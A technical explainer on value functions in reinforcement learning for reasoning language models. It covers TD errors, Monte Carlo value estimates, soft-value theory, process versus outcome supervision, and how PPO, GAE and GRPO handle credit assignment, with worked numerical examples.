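# Value functions in language-model reinforcement learning, and whether models can use them to deliberate before answering

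## What a value function means for a model that reasons before answering

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. In this setting, a value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is likely to end. Chess programs have long used one to compute a number for each side's prospects in the middle of a game, and they choose moves that lead to better numbers.

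A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many such models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to many thousands of tokens and include wrong turns, checks and fresh starts. Much of the training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The attempt usually receives a single score at the end. A value function would add a running estimate of how well the attempt is going. Two separate questions are whether such estimates improve a model's reasoning, and whether a model can form its own estimate and act on it before answering.

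### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi$ is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token in each state. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state, unlike with a robot or a card game. The reward is zero at every step until the model stops, when the whole response earns a score $R$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rollout is a complete response sampled from the policy.

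Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Implementations for language models usually set $\gamma = 1$, as Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so that the final score counts in full for every token. With that simplification the definitions, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) gives in a more general form, are short:

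$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V$, the value function, is the expected final reward if the current policy carries on from the partial text $s$. $Q$ is the same expectation once the next token is fixed as $a$. The advantage $A$ is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. When rewards are 0 or 1, an expected reward is just a probability, so $V(s)$ is the chance that the model will get the answer right from here. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses this fact to turn value estimation into an ordinary yes-or-no prediction problem. (Other scales exist. In *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) values run from −1 to 1.)

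The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares successive estimates. *GRPO-λ* (2025) writes it as

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward received at that step. In the middle of a trace $r_t$ is zero, and the TD error is simply the change in the chance of success. Because appending a token has no random outcome, the TD error of the true value function is exactly the advantage of the token. An estimated value function gives only an approximation to it, with errors from both of the estimates it subtracts.

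One equation then connects these quantities to training:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient, where $J$ is the average reward and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Lambert explains that the gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $a_t$ more likely, and the number it multiplies is a score for how good the token was. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely.

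The equation still holds if we replace $A$ with the final reward $R$, or with $R$ minus any number that depends only on the state. Subtracting such a number pushes equally on all possible next tokens, and because their probabilities must add up to 1, the pushes cancel out. These changes affect only the noise. A single final score is a very rough guide to the worth of one token among thousands, so the training algorithm needs many rollouts to average out the noise.

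### A worked example

Suppose a small model is given the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but the six multiples of 15 are in both groups, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model gets this right in three of eight attempts. In one of the correct attempts, it first adds 33 and 20 to get 53, then identifies the double counting and corrects the answer to 47.

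| Point in the trace | V | TD error of the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.375 | |
| After the wrong total, 53 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| After the model notices the double counting | 0.75 | +0.625 |
| Correct answer, 47 | 1 | +0.25 |

The last row sets the value of the finished answer equal to its reward. Many authors instead set this value to zero and count the reward separately. The last TD error is then 1 + 0 − 0.75, which is still 0.25.

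The three TD errors sum to 0.625, the final reward minus the value at the start (1 − 0.375), because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The TD errors thus divide the difference between the actual and expected reward among the steps of the attempt. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term credit assignment for working out such a division.

Without the value function, the model would be trained on the final score alone, minus its average success rate of 0.375. Every step of this attempt would then receive +0.625, including the wrong addition, so training on this one rollout would make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Over many rollouts, one in eight of the attempts that pass through the wrong total succeeds and receives +0.625, while the other seven fail and receive −0.375. The average is −0.25, the same as the TD error in the table. A correct value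 function therefore gives this −0.25 from a single attempt, while final scores give it only as an average over many.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) show the same pattern in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. In a trace where the model errs and later finds the right answer, their learned value function penalises the mistake and rewards the steps that correct it. Such turning points are fairly rare. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the change in success probability from step to step on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

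### Measuring value by repeated continuation

Anyone who can run the model can estimate the value of a half-finished trace by cutting the trace at that point, letting the model finish it many times, and counting the successes. If $M$ of $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the Monte Carlo estimate is $M/N$. This works for language because resubmitting the partial text returns the model to the earlier state, whereas few other environments let a learner restart from the middle. The values in the worked example could have come from eight continuations at each point, with three, one, six and eight successes. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) measures TD errors this way, cutting traces at paragraph breaks and subtracting each success rate from the next.

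Eight continuations give a crude measurement. The variance of an estimated success rate is $p(1-p)/N$, where $p$ is the true rate and $N$ is the number of continuations. If the true values are those in the table, the measured drop of 0.25 at the wrong addition would have a standard error of about 0.21, so a single measurement could easily miss it. The rise of 0.625 would have a similar error, 0.19, and would stand out. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations per point in training and 256 for their reference values. With 256, the error on the drop shrinks to about 0.04.

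Estimating values by sampling continuations takes a lot of computing time. Sampling 16 continuations from each break in a trace of 100 paragraphs produces 1,600 continuations. If they average half the length of the trace, measuring one attempt takes as much text as generating 800 full ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues reduced the computation by giving all the tokens in a reasoning step a single advantage. Even so, each round of training took up to twice as long as with ordinary PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a network to predict values) for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion.

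Labelling a large dataset takes a lot of computation. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) began with about 500,000 problems, generated six to eight responses to each, and ran eight continuations from each step. If each response had ten steps, labelling every step would take 240 to 320 million continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) also describes the method as computationally demanding.

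It takes less compute to train a network, called a critic, to predict the value directly from the partial text. Manvi and colleagues point out that this is hard because the critic has to know what would count as a right answer and also predict what the policy will do next.

### The same text can have different values

The superscript in $V^\pi$ denotes the model that will continue the text, and the value depends on that model as well as on the text. If a stronger model that habitually checks its sums continued from the wrong total of 53, its chance of success might be 0.9. The wrong step would then barely reduce the chance of success, so a correct value function would hardly penalise it.

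In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one of the rare wrong attempts, kept the first 10% to 90% of it, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer from there. The success rate starts near 1 and tends to fall towards 0 as more of the wrong attempt is kept, though not always steadily. They then trained the model from cut points where its success rate was close to one half. Afterwards, its accuracy fell more slowly when it continued from misleading beginnings, but it also gained slightly less than before from correct ones. Because training had changed the policy, the same kind of misleading text now had a higher value, and any stored value estimates would have been out of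 date.

Failed attempts can also have high value for much of their length. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed traces of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they plot, the continuations' success rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Labeling the whole attempt "failed" would hide that the model had a good chance of succeeding before the drop.

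How often models recover from detected failures depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, with "instruct" models, which answer more directly. It reports that thinking models recover at two to three times the rate of instruct models on some tasks that reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the instruct models recover more often.

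### Reward, value, process reward and stated confidence

This literature uses overlapping names for four quantities, including reward and value. A reward is a score the model receives, here at the end of the attempt, and a value is a forecast of that score. In the worked example, the reward stays at zero while the model makes a mistake and corrects it, but the value falls to 0.125 and then climbs to 0.75.

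A process reward scores an individual step and, in the strict sense, measures whether that step is correct. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which evaluates the current step, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution can still reach a correct answer. The total of 53 is wrong regardless of which policy continues from it, but its value may be 0.125 or 0.9 depending on the policy.

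Usage is looser than this. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that some authors call a value function a "process reward model". The confusion comes partly from how researchers label steps. Human annotation is expensive, so many teams run continuations from a step and call the step correct if any of them succeeds. By that rule, the wrong addition in the worked example counts as correct, because one of its eight continuations succeeded. *SCAN* (2025) notes that a model trained on such labels learns the potential of the model that wrote the continuations to succeed from a step, which can differ considerably from whether the step is correct.

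Zhang and colleagues trained one process reward model on about 860,000 samples labelled by continuation and another on only about 264,000 labelled by people. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the human-labelled model scored 56.5 and the continuation-labelled model 40.1. But the continuation-labelled model did slightly better at picking the best of eight complete answers, scoring 65.9% against 64.9%. That gap is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if continuation labels teach a model to forecast outcomes.

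An outcome reward model is more like a value function because it predicts at each token whether the final answer will be right. According to Lambert, outcome reward models are trained on a fixed collection of labelled solutions, while value functions are trained on the current policy's own attempts and used to compute advantages.

A model's stated confidence also differs from its value function. If a model writes "I am 90% sure", the policy generated those tokens like any others, and they may track the chance of success closely or not at all. One can test this by collecting many cases in which the model states 90% and checking whether about nine in ten end correctly. Even a well-calibrated statement usually concerns an answer the model has already written, whereas $V$ covers everything the model might still do, including changing that answer.

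### Sutskever's case for value functions

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, explained the appeal of value functions. In the usual method, he said, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it produces a solution, and the solution's grade then becomes the training signal for every action. The model learns nothing until then. A value function can provide a signal earlier. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, if a model works on a mathematics problem for a thousand steps and concludes that a direction is unpromising, training can penalize the decision to take that direction long before there is a final answer.

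He claimed only that a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, and that anything one can do with it one can also do without it, "just more slowly". The worked example supports this, since averaging enough final scores gives the same −0.25. But learning without a value function can be impractically slow. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, every score in a batch of practical size will likely be zero. A value function helps in that case only if it has learned from other problems what progress looks like.

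Patel questioned whether a network can learn which partial traces are promising, a doubt he attributed to the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The range of possible traces is very wide, and a programmer often has a wrong idea, goes back and changes something. Sutskever called this doubt a "lack of faith in deep learning" and said he expected value functions to come into use, if they had not already. Neither man offered measurements. Value is still well defined when a model backtracks, because $V$ averages over every recovery the policy might make. Backtracking may well make value harder to predict, but only experiments can show how much harder.

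Sutskever also compared value functions to human emotions. He cited a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. The comparison suggests how an internal sense of progress might help with making decisions, but it is not evidence about language models.

### Three possible uses

In the mathematics example, the conclusion after a thousand steps that a direction is unpromising could come from a training algorithm, a separate program that supervises the answer, or the model itself. It matters a great deal which one it comes from.

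During training, developers can run a critic alongside the policy, use its estimates to compute advantages, and discard it when training ends, so the finished model answers without a value function. Because the critic is only needed during training, it can use information the policy never gets, such as other graded attempts at the same problem, which Manvi and colleagues give to their critic. Good evidence that a critic helps training would come from two runs that share a starting model, problems and computing budget and differ only in how they estimate advantages, with both resulting models tested on new problems. PPO normally trains a critic and GRPO, a popular alternative, does not, so comparing them is informative to the extent that their other settings match.

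A search program can use a value function while a model is answering, without changing the model's weights. It might sample several possible next steps and keep the most promising, or end an attempt that has become unlikely to succeed, which is the purpose of the predictor in *Knowing When to Quit*. A fair test compares the search with a simpler method, such as sampling many complete answers and taking the most common one, using the same model and the same total compute, including the compute used for value estimates. Success would show that the program guides the model well, but not whether the model has any value estimate of its own.

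To use a value function itself, a model must carry a value estimate in its internal activity and act on it. Sentences such as "this isn't working, let me try another way" are weak evidence of this, because the model may have learned only where such phrases tend to appear. Two findings would make a stronger case. First, a probe, which is a small predictor trained on the model's internal activity, should predict the chance of success better than the difficulty of the question alone does. Second, lowering that internal quantity should make the model reconsider, and raising it should make the model continue, while its other abilities stay intact. Xu and colleagues have tried both kinds of test. They found small groups of neurons whose activity predicts value, and when they switched these off, accuracy on reasoning problems fell. They call the result preliminary, and accuracy would also fall if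 the neurons did some other job that reasoning requires.

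## Theory: does a good policy already contain a value function?

If a model's token probabilities already encoded its value estimates, nobody would need a critic or a probe to obtain them. Reinforcement learning theory links the two for an ideal policy, but the link provides less information about value than a model would need to judge its own progress. Under a training objective that rewards some randomness, the log-probability that the best possible policy gives to a token is proportional to the value of choosing that token minus the value of the text so far.

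### The identity

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. The bonus is $\tau$ times the entropy, $-\sum_a \pi \log \pi$, which is zero when the policy always picks the same token and highest when it picks all tokens equally often. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily the entropy counts relative to the reward.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best total of reward and later bonuses that any policy can expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. At $s$, the best policy maximises

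$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing, which happens only if the bracket has the same size for every token. Call that common size $V^*(s)$. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so $V^*(s)$ is also the best total available from $s$. Rearranging the bracket gives the identity:

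$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, it follows that

$$V^*(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

Researchers call $V^*$ the soft value because this formula is a smoothed maximum. $V^*$ is never below the largest $Q^*$ and approaches it as $\tau$ shrinks.

For text, the identity becomes simpler. Because each token leads to a single next state $s'$ and the reward comes only at the end, $Q^*(s,a)$ is just $V^*(s')$, with the final reward $R$ taking its place once the response is complete, and

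$$\tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is a TD error computed with soft values. Summing it over a whole response $y$ to a question $x$ cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\tau \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = R(y) - V^*(x)$.

### A small tree

Suppose a response has only two tokens. The first is "left" or "right". After "left" the two possible endings are worth 1 and 0, and after "right" both are worth 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, the soft values are

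$$V^*(\text{left}) = 0.5 \ln(e^{2} + e^{0}) = 0.5 \ln 8.389 \approx 1.063$$

$$V^*(\text{right}) = 0.5 \ln(e^{0} + e^{0}) = 0.5 \ln 2 \approx 0.347$$

$$V^*(\text{root}) = 0.5 \ln(8.389 + 2) \approx 1.170$$

The policy goes left with probability 8.389/10.389, or about 0.807. Half the logarithm of that probability is −0.107, which equals the change in soft value from the root to the left branch (1.063 − 1.170). For the right branch, both quantities are about −0.82.

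These soft values differ from the chance of success. The policy's chance of reaching the good ending is 0.881 after going left, 0 after going right, and 0.711 at the root. The soft value on the left is above 1, so it can't be a probability. The soft value on the right is positive although every ending there fails, because the objective still gives a bonus for choosing at random between two equally bad endings. Going left also lowers the soft value while raising the chance of success. A log-probability is never positive, so under this objective no token can raise the soft value, and better tokens lower it less.

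Developers more often penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The identity then contains a ratio of probabilities:

$$\tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

If the reference model gives each branch equal probability at both forks of the tree, the best policy stays the same, but its soft values change.

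| Point in the tree | Soft value with entropy bonus | Soft value with reference penalty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1.170 | 0.477 | 0.711 |
| After "left" | 1.063 | 0.717 | 0.881 |
| After "right" | 0.347 | 0 | 0 |

Going left now raises the soft value by 0.24. It also raises the chance of success, but still by a different amount, and the same policy is optimal with two different value functions.

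### Language models as value functions

*From r to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the identity to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. The paper interprets the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, as $Q^*$. Under this interpretation, every language model is the optimal policy for some reward, and DPO adjusts the model until that reward agrees with people's preferences. The log-ratio of the model's token probabilities to the reference model's then gives a score for each token, although people judged only complete responses.

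The researchers tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 and the job was a management position. The token scores changed mainly at these two false details. This is a qualitative example, and the researchers call for larger studies.

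Their second test concerned search. They proved that searching for the text with the highest reward plus future value is the same as searching for the text to which the optimal policy assigns the highest probability. Beam search looks for high-probability text by extending several of the most probable partial texts in parallel. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than with one, according to GPT-4's judgments on 256 test posts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often. The gain fits the theory, but the decline with more beams suggests that the model's probabilities were only an approximate guide to quality.

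*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation in a different way, starting from an energy-based model, which scores complete responses and gives each a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Any distribution over complete responses can be split into next-token probabilities like a language model's. When the energy-based model's distribution is split this way, each logit equals the token's own reward plus the soft value of the text that follows. A language model that matched such a distribution exactly would therefore have to account for every possible ending when choosing its first token.

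This bears on whether next-token training can produce planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that the training objective is short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues proved that a next-token predictor that minimises its loss perfectly is equivalent to the best energy-based model, which takes later tokens into account. They concluded that failures to plan come from the difficulty of reaching that minimum. They confirmed the equivalence on tiny synthetic models, for which they could sum the scores of all possible responses.

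Such a sum can't be computed for real models, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens it has about $10^{5000}$ terms. The error bound also weakens as responses get longer. If no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the divergence between the model and the ideal is at most $2T\varepsilon$ for responses of up to $T$ tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, so the probabilities that the model and the ideal assign to a typical response could still differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

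### What the identity leaves open

Every model is optimal for some reward, but that reward need not have anything to do with correct answers. Any model, good or bad, is already the optimal policy if it earns $\tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each token it writes, and its soft value is then zero everywhere. To conclude anything about correctness, one must show that the model is close to optimal for a reward that measures correctness. Xu and colleagues cite the identity as motivation rather than proof in their search for value-predicting neurons, and they look for neurons that predict the current policy's chance of success.

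The identity also gives only differences in value. Suppose every answer to one question scores 1 and every answer to another scores 0. Under an entropy bonus, the optimal policy picks evenly among the answers in both cases, so its token probabilities are identical even though the values differ by 1. A model deciding whether a problem is worth more effort would need the value itself. Someone who knows the score of one complete response can recover it, since $V^*(x) = R(y) - \tau \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$. In the tree, the good ending scores 1 and has probability 0.711, which gives back the value of 1.170. But a model partway through a problem does not have the score.

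If the logits equal $Q^*/\tau$, the soft value is $\tau$ times the logarithm of their summed exponentials, so the level can be read from them. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every logit leaves all the token probabilities unchanged, so the policy does not determine the sum. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) offers a rough check. It applies this formula, with the sign reversed, to a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and compares the result with how much rewards varied among several attempts at the same puzzle. The correlation was 0.54 on the tokens that stated moves, but could not be distinguished from noise on the reasoning tokens. Variation in reward is not the same as success, so this tests only indirectly whether the formula gives the value, but it gives no sign that the sum tracks progress during reasoning.

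Even if the probabilities imply a value, the model may be unable to use it. A lookup table that stored only the tree's branch probabilities would satisfy the identity exactly. An outside observer could calculate soft values from the table, but the table wouldn't store them, so no later step could look them up. A neural network might compute values while computing the logits, or it might have learned good token choices more directly. The output probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by measuring what happens inside the network.

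Limited computation can also keep a model from matching the ideal policy. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a network that sees only the text so far would have to compute a value that depends on all possible futures. Lin, Jaech and colleagues, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, show why this can be impossible. A standard language model's computation per token grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so even with more training data, the model cannot match distributions whose next-token probabilities are harder to compute than that. For example, a program can easily check a proposed factor of a large number, but at a low temperature the optimal policy would have to get the first digit of a factor right immediately, which requires more or less solving the problem first.

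A reasoning trace eases this limit because it lets the model do many steps of computation before answering. Search can also supply the missing computation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as a way to do the search once, during training, so that the model need not repeat it for every input. The identity does not determine how much of the search a trained network can replace.

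### Whether step-by-step feedback is necessary

If a policy does not come with a usable value function, a developer may want to provide feedback on individual steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked how much data this could save in principle. They compared records of past attempts that include a reward for each step (process supervision) with records that include only the total reward (outcome supervision).

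Their method fits a model of step rewards whose sum matches the total for each recorded attempt. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that expects them. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the policy that collected the data. Guarantees for process supervision depend on the same $C$, so outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data as attempts get longer.

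This is surprising because a reward model could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3, and still match every total. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same state. If a state has ten routes leading in and ten leading out, the errors must cancel in all hundred combinations, which is possible only if all ten routes in have the same error. The errors therefore still cancel when a new policy recombines the routes.

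Text does not have this structure, because two derivations that arrive at the same equation still differ in their earlier text and so are different states. Jia and colleagues note that for a language model choosing tokens, $C$ essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of complete attempts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose the right token at each of 20 forks, that ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Process supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees are then weak for a dataset of realistic size. A network that treats similar partial solutions alike may do better than this worst case.

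Their second result is more directly useful for language models. They proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, while a Q-function cannot always do so. To see the difference in a two-step example, suppose that every ending after a safe first step scores 0.9, while a risky first step leads to ten endings, one of which scores 1 and the rest 0. The policy that supplies the values picks at random at both steps, so its average score is 0.9 after the safe step, 0.1 after the risky one and 0.5 at the start.

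| Best route through each branch | True score | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| Risky, then the good ending | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q takes the safe route instead of the better one, because the sum counts a promising position again at every step. The advantages add up to the true score minus 0.5, so they rank the routes correctly. Developers make the mistake in the middle column when they estimate a step's chance of success by continuing from it and then use that chance as the step's reward. They can avoid this by rewarding the change in the estimate.

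The first result assumes a fixed set of recorded attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data, as language models do in most reinforcement learning. It presents an algorithm that needs only outcome rewards and a polynomial number of attempts if the problem's coverage coefficient is moderate. But it also constructs two-step problems in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts exponential in the number of reward parameters, $d$. With a reward for each step, a number roughly proportional to $d^2$ is enough. Some problems therefore require step-by-step feedback to be learned efficiently, though nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning is one of them.

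The feedback in those constructed problems gives new information about each step. A critic that learns only from final scores adds no such information, so it cannot overcome a limit that applies to every learner trained only on outcomes. It can still make better use of the scores, for instance by reducing noise in the policy gradient over long traces. Results about the number of attempts do not directly measure this benefit.

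### Learning from an expert's values

Another way to obtain a good policy is to copy one, as developers do when they train a small model (the learner) to imitate a larger one (the expert). In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) examined what the learner's network must be able to represent. It must reproduce the probability of every action, including arbitrary choices between equally good ones, to copy the expert's behaviour, but it may need only the expert's value function to match the expert's score. The value function does not depend on those arbitrary choices and can be much simpler.

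The OVI algorithm works through the positions of a response in order. The learner writes up to a given position, and the expert supplies the token it would choose next. OVI then searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that rates the expert's choices furthest above the learner's. It shifts the learner's probabilities towards tokens that this function rates highly, and repeats the search and the shift many times. If eventually no candidate rates the expert's choices clearly above the learner's, and the expert's true value function is among the candidates, the learner must score about as well as the expert.

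This works only if the learner can query the expert about its own attempts. If it has only a fixed set of expert demonstrations, the amount of data it needs can grow with the number of states, even in a two-step problem with just two candidate value functions. A value function measures how good actions are, but a learner that chooses a different action from the expert's can end up in states that the demonstrations don't include.

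For reasoning traces, an earlier method by Joshi and colleagues requires the learner to represent only the reward for a complete response, but it must search over all possible responses, and their number grows exponentially with length. OVI replaces this search with one manageable problem per token, but its value network must be able to represent the expert's chance of success from every partial trace. This moves part of the difficulty from the search into the network. For a problem like factoring, where judging a partial answer is nearly as hard as finding a full one, a network of practical size may be unable to represent that function. The number of expert queries in OVI's guarantee also grows with the fifth power of the length, which for 1,000 tokens is $10^{15}$ before any other factors.

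Viano and colleagues tested a simplified version on four small control tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated environments. The expert networks had 64 neurons per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 neurons per layer, the methods that copy actions also did well. They did worse as the learners got smaller, while OVI still performed well with only two neurons per layer. The researchers did not test a language model, and they leave open whether the advantage would carry over to one.

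## How a critic is trained on reasoning traces, and why many developers dropped it

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning seldom have an expert they can query for values, so they have to learn a value function from the model's own attempts. PPO, introduced in 2017, does this with a critic, which is usually a second language model about as large as the policy. Developers replace its last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that outputs a single number. In early 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published prominent reasoning models trained without a critic, and both explained why. Researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere meanwhile looked for the faults that made critics unreliable and found ways to correct several of them.

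### One round of PPO

A round of PPO has five stages:

1. The policy writes one or more complete responses to each problem in a batch.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the response a score, $R$.
3. The critic reads each response and predicts $V$ at every token.
4. The training program combines the predictions and the score into an advantage for every token.
5. The training program uses the advantages to update the policy, and adjusts the critic to bring its predictions closer to the results.

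In the simplest version, the critic's loss at each token is $\tfrac12\,(V_\phi(s_t) - R)^2$, where $\phi$ is the critic's weights. Similar partial texts can lead to right or wrong answers, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is their average score, which for 0/1 rewards is the success rate.

PPO often reuses a batch of responses for several small policy updates. By the later ones, the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the responses. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its old one, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises the average of

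$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 10% brings no further gain once its probability passes 12%. A token with a negative advantage brings no further gain once its probability falls below 8%. The limit keeps one noisy batch from changing the policy too much.

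### What λ controls

Stage 4 normally uses generalised advantage estimation, or GAE. It adds up the TD errors from the current token to the end of the response, giving later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which would otherwise multiply each $\lambda$, is 1 as before. When $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the token's own TD error. When $\lambda = 1$, it is the sum of that error and all later ones, in which the intermediate values cancel to leave $R - V(s_t)$.

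In the counting problem, the model's correct attempt passed through values of 0.375, 0.125, 0.75 and 1. Treating each step as one action gives these advantages:

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 33 and 20 to get 53 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Notices the double counting | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Corrects the answer to 47 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0, the wrong addition gets a penalty immediately if the critic's values are right. At λ = 1, it gets credit because this attempt succeeded, and its credit comes to −0.25 only when averaged over many attempts.

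Lowering λ reduces noise in the policy's updates but lets the critic's errors bias them. At λ = 1, even a bad critic does not bias the updates, because its prediction at the current token depends only on the state and cancels out on average. Below 1, the critic's predictions at later tokens partly replace the observed score, which researchers call bootstrapping, so errors in those predictions affect which tokens training makes more likely.

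λ can also affect the critic itself. Many implementations train it towards $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$. At λ = 1 this target is simply $R$, but below 1 the critic learns partly from its own predictions.

The usual default for λ in generalized advantage estimation is 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces this default to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and their total is very noisy. A mathematics problem with a single score at the end has less of this noise.

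### A group average in place of the critic

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same problem, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the response receives this one number. In the counting problem, three of eight attempts succeed, so every step of the model's correct attempt, including the wrong addition, again gets 0.625 before scaling. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.484 raises this to about 1.29. Every token of a failed attempt gets about −0.77 after the same scaling.

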